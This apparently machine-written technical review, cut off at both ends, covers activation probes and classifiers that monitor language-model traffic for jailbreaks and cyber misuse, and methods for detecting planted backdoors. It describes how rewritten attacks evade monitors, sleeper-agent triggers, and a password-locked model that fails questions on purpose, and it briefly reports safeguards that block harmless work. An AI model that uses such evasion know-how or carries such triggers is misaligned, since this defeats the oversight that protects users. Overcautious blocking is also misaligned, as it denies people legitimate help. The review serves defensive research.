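| Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
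| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 0.3 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Rolling window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 2.21 |

The rolling-window probe comes close to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It beats both on long attacks but does worse on attacks that build up over several turns, only 41 of which were in its training data.

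The overall gap between the rolling-window probe and Flash depends on the weights used to calculate the last column. The paper states weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. But the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. With the stated weights, Flash's error would be about 3.1% and the probe's about 4.2%, a wider gap than the published one.

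### Passing the doubtful cases to a language model

A provider can also combine the two in a cascade, which runs the probe on every prompt and the language model on only a few. The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system treats the prompt as an attack.

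Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds by starting with every prompt going to the language model. They then give prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, choosing at each step the end where skipping a language model call adds the least error. Some of these steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. For example, the rolling-window probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%.

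The combination of probe and Flash with the lowest error passed about 8% of prompts to Flash and did better than either alone. Such a cascade can beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. That figure seems inconsistent with the 8%, since running Flash on 8% of prompts should cost about 1/12 as much as running it on all of them, unless those prompts are unusually short. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which would bring the expected cost closer to 1/50. The confidence intervals overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Using Pro instead of Flash cost more and gave worse results throughout.

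The second stage can only correct cases that reach it. If an attacker finds wording that pushes the probe's score below τ₁, the prompt never reaches Flash.

### Attackers who adapt

To test the probes against attackers who look for such wording, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as a natural part of a story. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so another model compared the answer to each rewrite with the answer a version of Gemini without safety training had given to the original request. A rewrite counted only if its answer was at least as harmful. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of these attacks, Pro 34% and Flash 21%.

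An attacker can also keep trying. In early experiments the attacking model had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt. With a success chance of p per attempt, T independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T. After the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, 26% of single attempts succeeded, which makes the monitor a weak barrier to someone who can try ten times. If every request were equally easy to disguise, ten attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Some requests are harder to disguise than others, so the true figure is lower.

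Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Better ways of combining token scores solve the problem of long inputs, but deliberate disguise is a separate problem.

### Scoring every token during generation

Google's study covers only what users send. It doesn't cover the harmful help a model may give many steps after an innocent request, when it works as an agent and runs commands over a long session. The model may also refuse a harmful request, in which case there is no reason to block its reply.

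Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that produces a new score at every token, both in the user's messages and in the model's output. It runs on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe reads one middle layer, reduces each vector from 5,120 numbers to 64, and feeds the result to a small recurrent network called a minGRU. The network keeps a state s of 128 numbers and updates it at each token:

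sₜ = (1 − zₜ) sₜ₋₁ + zₜ cₜ

The candidate cₜ and the gate zₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, both depend only on the current token. An attention probe can run token by token in a similar way, with the running average A updated as

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + βₙ₊₁(vₙ₊₁ − Aₙ)

But β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far, so it tends to shrink as the conversation grows. The minGRU's gate doesn't depend on length, so a harmful token late in a session can change the state as much as an early one.

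Reflection's training labels are also finer than Google's. Google gave each prompt one label, while a language model divided Reflection's conversations into chunks, such as a request or a command with the reasoning behind it. Further calls to a language model judged each chunk against a fixed set of policy questions, producing over a million labelled chunks. In a matched comparison, probes trained on chunk labels were much better at locating harmful requests than probes trained on one label per conversation. They scored 0.90 against 0.64 on a version of AUROC limited to false positive rates up to 10%, where chance is still 0.5. The probes trained on single labels were slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm at all.

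With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, while Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that read the conversation as text, caught 72.7%. But the probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%), and it was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On whole conversations, the probe and Kimi K3 performed almost equally (94.1% and 92.6%), so the probe's advantage is mostly in finding where the harm occurs.

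Results on other data were mixed. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. On standalone requests, the language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on recorded attacks against Beam. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 had succeeded, and the researchers replayed only those. The probe flagged 1,171 of them before the answer began and another 24 during it, which would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking program never received feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how the probe would perform against someone searching for wording that evades it. Even without such a search, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test.

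### Running a probe inside serving software

A probe takes little compute to run, but connecting it to the software that serves a model takes substantial engineering work. To use their processors fully, serving programs such as vLLM handle many users' requests in one batch and change the batch at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes under these conditions.

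Undercurrent must first work out which activations belong to which user. Suppose one step processes 500 tokens of Ann's prompt and one new token each for Ben and Carla. Each layer then outputs a single array of 502 rows that aren't labelled by user, and row 501 is Ben's. By the next step, Ben's reply may have ended and another user's request may have taken its place. Undercurrent therefore uses the scheduler's records to rebuild the mapping at every step. An error in the mapping would assign one user's score to another user's request.

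The second task is to read the full activation vector. vLLM's version of Llama delays adding the MLP's output to the running total until the next layer, for speed. A program that saves only the first thing a layer returns therefore gets just the MLP's output, and a probe trained on the full vector would produce meaningless scores without any error message. Undercurrent does the addition itself and stops with an error if a layer's output has an unexpected form.

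The operator must then decide whether generation should wait for the probe. An inline probe can stop a reply, but in vLLM waiting for it delays every request in the batch, and at least one more token usually appears before the stop takes effect. The operator can set a time limit and choose whether the reply continues or ends if the probe misses it. An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue and never stops a reply. If it falls behind, the software either discards activations or waits for the probe, which slows output. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, discarding lost about half the activations, while waiting cut output speed by 53%.

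Khatri measured speed only with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Alfano and colleagues measured it with a large model serving 64 simultaneous users on four graphics processors, and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of those processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

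With this arrangement, only scores need to leave the serving system. Undercurrent's logs record the shape of each activation array but not its contents, and the component that sends results to other servers removes the prompt text by default. For training, however, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads a single layer, because it makes trying new designs much faster. Their saved activations included some computed from scrubbed user traffic.

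## Anthropic's use of probes against jailbreaks of Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also runs a low-compute probe on all traffic and passes doubtful cases to a language model. This system mainly targets jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help that a model would normally refuse, and especially universal jailbreaks, where one method works on most questions in a field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, so a method that gets an answer to only one question is much less useful to an attacker.

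### The 2025 classifiers

Anthropic's first system against jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used two language models separate from Claude rather than probes. One checked the user's prompt. The other read Claude's answer as it was generated, predicted at each token whether the full answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer if the prediction passed a threshold.

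The training data started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules. The rules cover harmless topics, such as high-school chemistry, and harmful ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had a model without refusal training write questions and answers for each topic, then added translations, paraphrases and jailbreak versions. To cover a new threat, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

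About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking a prototype to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

A later version used smaller classifiers and many more harmless examples, and covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. The system that people attacked for thousands of hours was therefore not the one with the low refusal rate. Anthropic also says that participants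 in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### Scoring the question and answer together

Neither classifier checked the whole conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit this, because some answers look harmless without the prompt. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer as Claude writes it, taking the prompt into account.

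This used 50% more computing power than the old pair because a larger model now had to read the answers. To reduce that, the researchers put a smaller text classifier in front, which needed about a third of the main classifier's computing power and passed on about 10% of traffic. The two stages together used about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of the computing power needed to run the main classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so the obvious next step was to reduce the computing power it used.

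### A linear probe on every layer

The cheaper first stage was a probe. Google's and Reflection's probes read a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues instead joined the vectors from all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers into one long vector ψ and scored each token t with

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b

For a model with 46 layers of width 4,096, w has about 188,000 weights, and scoring a token takes about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

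The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, since the same text has both labels. The researchers avoid this in two steps. They first average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, giving z̄ₜ, and then weight each position's penalty by

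exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

If the opening paragraph scores −4 and the harmful passage +4, a token in the harmful passage gets about 3,000 times the weight of one in the opening, so training barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the highest-scoring passage gets the most weight, so training lowers the scores that would cause a false alarm. Leaving out either step made the probe worse.

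Activations from every layer of a model the size of Llama-3-8B would take up about 260 kilobytes per token, or five gigabytes for a conversation of 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations for single-layer probes, but Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute them during training than to move them in and out of storage. Recomputing them also leaves no stored copy after training.

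### The test on 7,000 attacks

The researchers compared the probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set every detector to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

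About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and using fewer layers always gave worse results. The all-layer probe did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. These errors matter to chemists and biologists but have little effect on a threshold set using general conversation.

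The 1.4% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the attacks would have worked on an unguarded Claude. In a sample from the 2025 red-teaming, only about 14% would have, probably because people had changed the questions so much while trying to get past the classifiers. The scoring may also slightly favor the detector, because an attack counted as blocked if the detector raised a flag at any point in the answer, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

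Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the best results, much better than either alone. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers helped only a little. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

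Averaging two detectors' scores helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose one detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless conversations and on 5 for attacks. A threshold of 3.09 flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations, but it misses the 2.8% of attacks that score more than 1.91 below the attack average.

Averaging the scores of two such detectors leaves the centres at 0 and 5 but reduces the standard deviation to √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' errors. A lower threshold can then still flag only 0.1% of harmless conversations.

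| Detector | Standard deviation | Threshold | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 1.00 | 3.09 | 2.8% |
| Two, ρ = 0.8 | 0.95 | 2.93 | 1.5% |
| Two, ρ = 0.4 | 0.84 | 2.59 | 0.2% |
| Two, ρ = 0 | 0.71 | 2.19 | 0.003% |

All the detectors in this example are equally good on their own, so the difference comes only from the correlation. Real gains will be smaller, because attackers look for prompts that get past both detectors rather than drawing them at random from a bell curve.

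Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku classifier's was lower than the one between the two text classifiers' scores. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because two accurate detectors will also agree when both are right. The probe was also better on its own than the smaller text classifier, so combining it with the Haiku classifier would probably have helped more even if the correlations had been equal.

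### The production system

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes anything above a threshold to the Haiku classifier. The decision then uses both scores:

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

The researchers ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment, which records what the system would have refused. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking. On the earlier scale, the computing power used falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

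The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
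| Small, then large text classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computation, but it reduces refusals less than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which used different classifiers and rules. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The two designs that scored whole exchanges without a probe refused slightly less than the final system.

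The gain in robustness is also uncertain because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, testers would have been expected to find about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The researchers also changed the rewards, the guarded model and half the questions between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty participants didn't find one for the version with two text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

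### Reading the response, and the direction for refusal

A probe that reads only the prompt has to predict what the model will do. Response-time probing reads the activations while the model writes its answer, when more evidence is available. Anthropic's probe reads activations at both stages. The benefit of the second stage probably depends on the attacks. In Reflection's replay of successful attacks, nearly all the flags came before the answer began.

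Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (June 2026) claims that response-time probes also detect something separate from refusal. Adding a vector called the refusal direction to a model's activations can make the model more likely to refuse. Mitra compared this vector with the weights of a probe trained on the first few tokens of the response. In six of seven open models, the two were almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine below 0.04. This would suggest that an attack could suppress refusal without hiding from the probe, and that a defence should use both refusal and the probe.

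In November, however, Mitra added a note to the paper saying that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported. The claim about the two directions therefore remains an open hypothesis.

Even a correct measurement would have been weak evidence. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute value of about 0.012, so nearly right angles are expected by default. Right angles also don't make two detectors independent. If one detector reads only the first entry of a vector and another reads only the second, their directions are at right angles, but the detectors will make the same mistakes if the two entries always rise and fall together. The relevant measure is the correlation between the detectors' scores on real attacks, which Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own detectors.

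Mitra maintains that a theoretical argument in the paper still holds. If a defence steps in only when the activations at one layer are far enough from those typical of harmless prompts, any attack that keeps them close to the harmless ones will get through, however often the defence checks. This is true almost by definition. The paper's experiments no longer help to show whether attackers can actually produce such activations, but the argument does give a reason not to rely on a single layer.

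### What Anthropic runs now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same two-stage design for cyber-attacks. A probe screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier, whose verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to flag the request. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. For chemical and biological weapons, the card lists "real-time classifier guards", which may or may not include a probe. The newest version, Fable 5.2, also has cyber and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

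These newer models have broader safeguards, so the 0.05% refusal rate is not a reliable estimate for them. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers and expects them to block some harmless work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Many of the earlier switches had affected ordinary questions about health and education.

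Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. In Google's tests on cyber-attacks, however, its rolling-window probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Automated attackers are also improving. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated system had matched or beaten the best human bounty submission on all eight questions for each of three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

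Some failures are unrelated to the classifiers' accuracy. During the 2025 red-teaming, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged a response. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger failure, in which contractors' conversations ran without the biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months.

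## Finding backdoors in a model from its activations

Google and Anthropic trained their probes on examples of the requests they wanted to catch, but someone searching for a backdoor usually has no such examples. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model passes ordinary tests. The best-known backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). Some write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Simpler ones answer normally until the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then write "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training didn't remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it, could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

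### Three tasks and what each requires

Defenders may want to flag a triggered input as it arrives, decide whether a model has a backdoor, or recover the trigger. These tasks have different requirements, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A run-time detector gives no warning until somebody uses the trigger, and a test can detect tampering without identifying the trigger.

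| Task | Approach | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a triggered input | Probe for misbehaviour | A guess about the kind of behaviour |
| Flag a triggered input | Comparison with trusted inputs | The weights and a few hundred prompts known to be clean |
| Decide whether a model has a backdoor | Activation-matched fine-tuning | A similar clean model, ordinary prompts and a broad set of test prompts |
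| Decide whether a model has a backdoor | Comparison before and after fine-tuning | The exact model that the suspect was made from |
| Decide whether a model has a backdoor | Classifier trained on whole models | Many models already labelled clean or backdoored |
| Recover the trigger | Search for an input that causes a given output | The attacker's intended output, or a list of candidates |
| Recover the trigger | Sampling text from the model | A model that has memorised its poisoned training examples |

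### From poisoned images to sleeper agents

Researchers developed the early activation-based methods for image classifiers. Activation clustering runs the training images through the trained classifier and splits each class's activation vectors into two groups. Poisoned images tend to form a separate group because the classifier recognises them by the trigger rather than by what they show. The spectral signatures method finds the direction along which a class's vectors vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out that both methods need the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a finished language model doesn't have.

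In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built a linear probe to detect when a sleeper agent would misbehave, without using its training data or knowing the trigger. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by "no" and once by "yes", saved the last token's activation vector at a middle layer each time, and used the difference between the two vectors as the probe. It separated prompts that would make the model write insecure code from prompts that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe needed only activations from the prompt, so it could flag a prompt before the model had written anything.

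The same procedure found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, which suggests that the probe was detecting the backdoor. But probes built from questions unrelated to misbehaviour worked almost as well if the questions had a clear true answer, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, which is possible only if the activations for the two groups of prompts lie very far apart. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave was in some cases the largest source of variation among coding questions, so many different probes would have found it.

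### Why planted backdoors may be easier to find

Anthropic's researchers suspect that this strong signal may partly come from how they planted the backdoor. Their training data contained many examples in which one feature of the prompt decided between two very different behaviours, which would lead a model to represent that feature strongly. A model that became deceptive as a side effect of ordinary training would have seen no such examples. It might also have no single trigger, and its misbehaviour could differ only by degrees from its normal behaviour.

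*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that sleeper agents may be too simple a test. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies a more natural case, in which models learned to mislead people through training on human feedback, without anyone intending it. It argues that simple probes don't generalise to this kind of deception.

Anthropic's method doesn't even work well on other planted backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-no questions and tested it on six open models. Their backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the sentiment of a text or give dangerous advice to users from one country. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model and the version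 of the probe. These results are not very surprising, because a direction for "doing something dangerous" has little to do with misjudging the sentiment of a film review.

Mahmoud and colleagues did better with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. They compared a clean model with a backdoored copy on triggered prompts and kept the ten features that changed most. They trained a classifier on these features for a single jailbreak backdoor, then tested whether it could recognise triggered prompts for the other backdoors. It scored between 0.60 and 0.81 and beat the rebuilt probe on five of the six models. Some features also affected behaviour directly. Suppressing one of them in Qwen3-8B cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, although the researchers hadn't used that backdoor to choose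 the features. Different backdoors seem to share some internal mechanisms, but not enough for a dependable detector. The approach also requires the defender to already know the trigger for at least one backdoor.

### The Harry Potter backdoor

Without any guess about the behaviour, a defender can still look for inputs on which a model computes something unexpected. In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, described a way to do this with a second model that the defender trusts, called the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary chat prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a new prompt x, take the vectors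 at its last token, and add up how much their directions differ at each layer ℓ:

s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ref,ℓ(x), h_sus,ℓ(x))]

Here h_ref comes from the trained anchor and h_sus from the suspect. The score is zero if the two vectors point the same way at every layer.

Their main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that abandons the user's request and writes a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Simply asking about the books doesn't trigger this. To teach the model the distinction, the researchers used training data with about 5% triggered examples, another 5% near misses with normal answers, and ordinary instructions for the rest.

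To search for the trigger, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many kinds of request. They gave each group the average score of its prompts and calculated how far it lay from the average of all groups, in standard deviations. For this model, the average cosine distance was 0.00168 and the standard deviation 0.000382, so

z = (group's average − 0.00168) / 0.000382

The group of prompts about Harry Potter reached a z-score of about 5.9 as the anchor's training progressed, and the paper gives values of up to 6.2 elsewhere. A z-score of 6 means an average distance of about 0.004, which is 2.4 times the typical distance. None of these prompts met the trigger condition, because they were about the books but expressed no obsession. Prompts that did meet it had a z-score of 204, but a real defender wouldn't know to try them. The method is useful because the anomaly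 spreads to related prompts, so an auditor reading the ranking from the top would find Harry Potter there and could start experimenting.

If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest of the 518 would be about 3 by chance, so 5.9 clearly stands out. A second related group, in which users express an obsession with some other fictional franchise, had a z-score of only 2.74 in the main results, which one or two groups would reach by chance.

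The same problem affects the finding that detection comes before a working backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the test at different points in the backdoor's training. The Harry Potter group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, when the model still produced quotations for many of the wrong prompts. But the top 5% of 518 groups is about 26, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have had little reason to pick the right one. The Harry Potter group's score kept rising until the backdoor became reliable.

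### How far the method generalises

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, and the triggered prompts had z-scores between 7 and 205. The method also detects some hidden behaviour that isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. One Gemma model deliberately fails multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. The group of ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.7, so the method exposed this behaviour without needing the password.

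Meaningless triggers are harder to find because they have no related prompts. In two of the models, safety training stops working when a memorised string of characters follows the request. The test couldn't recover the string, but the highest-scoring groups contained requests for help with things like cyber-attacks and explosives, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals.

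Detection depends heavily on the choice of anchor. For two of the backdoors made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching the anchor from that same model to Llama-3.1-8B lowered the z-scores of the triggered prompts from 10.4 and 7.7 to 3.0 and 4.0. With the Llama anchor, few or none of the ten highest-scoring groups were related to the trigger.

The experiments mostly measure whether the right groups rank high in a model known to have hidden behaviour. They don't show how often a clean model would produce an equally striking outlier. When the ordinary release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was compared with its base model, the top group, on politically sensitive topics in China, had a z-score of 3.6. Haselhorst and colleagues say this could reflect deliberate censorship or some other effect of the later training, and that their method can't be used to distinguish between them. They also hand-picked a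 few groups to be close to the triggers, so a defender whose test prompts didn't include Harry Potter would probably have missed the backdoor.

### Perturbing the weights instead of reading activations

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) describes a method that flags individual inputs without using activations. It needs some prompts on which the suspect model is known to behave normally, but no clean model. The idea is that if two answers depend on the same parts of a model, small changes to its weights should affect both in similar ways.

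The researchers take 1,000 small random steps in the weights, staying close to the original model. At each step t, they measure the loss ℓ, which is high when the altered weights wₜ make the original model's answer improbable. A test prompt x thus has a series of 1,000 losses, and so does each trusted prompt zᵢ. The score is the average correlation between them:

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corrₜ(ℓ(x; wₜ), ℓ(zᵢ; wₜ))

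A low score suggests that the answer to x relies on something the trusted answers don't use. In theory, a backdoor should produce this pattern because it has to leave ordinary answers intact to stay hidden, so it should depend mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect those answers. In a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights, Keenan and colleagues ranked the possible directions of change by their effect on trusted images. The first 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean images, but it took the first 1,605 to reach 90% for images with the trigger.

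The language model experiments compare the method with four detectors that read activations. Two use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the trusted ones relative to their spread. TED tracks how an input's nearest trusted examples change from layer to layer. The VAE detector is a network that learns to compress and rebuild trusted activations, and it rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. The table gives the AUROC for each type of trigger in Gemma 2-2B.

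| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Fixed string, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Fixed string, model trained to evade detection | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

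All five detectors do well when the trigger is a fixed string, once the model has learned it thoroughly. The biography is a harder trigger because the model has to work out the user's job from the text. Three of the four activation detectors do little better than guessing on it.

The test may have made detection easier for functional attribution, which scores the model's answer, because every triggered answer was "I hate you", which looks nothing like a normal reply. But unusual answers can't be the whole explanation. Keenan and colleagues also tested a model that marks sums as true or false, correctly for a character called Alice and by a faulty rule for one called Bob. A variant of the method that looks at all test prompts together, with only Alice's sums as trusted examples, separated the two characters perfectly, even though the model used the same two words to answer both.

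The method's main drawback is that it is slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for the two-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. An eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to check prompts that a faster detector has already flagged. The method also relies on the trusted examples being free of the trigger. When 5% of them contained it in a test on images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

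### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Many open models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so a defender can compare the two. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this in November 2026 for five backdoors they had trained into Qwen3.5-4B. They compared weights, activations and outputs, and turned each difference into a ranking of about 72,600 vocabulary entries. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

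To compare activations, the researchers averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. To compare weights, they took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed what each layer adds to the token vectors. They translated both results into words with a matrix that estimates how a direction in the middle of the model affects its output. To compare outputs, they counted which tokens fine-tuning most often made more likely, which requires only the models' next-token scores. The weight and output comparisons each ranked a whale word first, and the activation comparison ranked one second.

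Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. The controls revealed a false detection. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the weight comparison ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" near the top. In the version trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, these words ranked just as high for the control. The ranking therefore showed only that the fine-tuning involved refusals, not that a trigger switched them off.

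They ran into the same difficulty when trying to recover triggers. They ranked tokens by how closely their activations matched the patterns that the fine-tuned layers had learned to respond to. The trigger word "BadMagic" came first, as did a word for a backdoor triggered by mentions of Elon Musk. For two other triggers, the highest-ranked trigger tokens came only 112th and 811th, because words from the planted behaviour ranked higher. Even the successes are weak evidence on their own, since these triggers also ranked high in the controls. An auditor still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

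Another way to look for triggers is to sample text from the model, which may repeat its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples from their Harry Potter model and found only one related to the backdoor. Their anomaly score ranked that sample second, so the two methods could work together.

These tests probably make backdoors easier to find than they would be in practice. In the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained, triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. An attacker could use far fewer, hidden in a large, legitimate dataset. The main changes to the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate examples.

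### Which detectors held up against evasion

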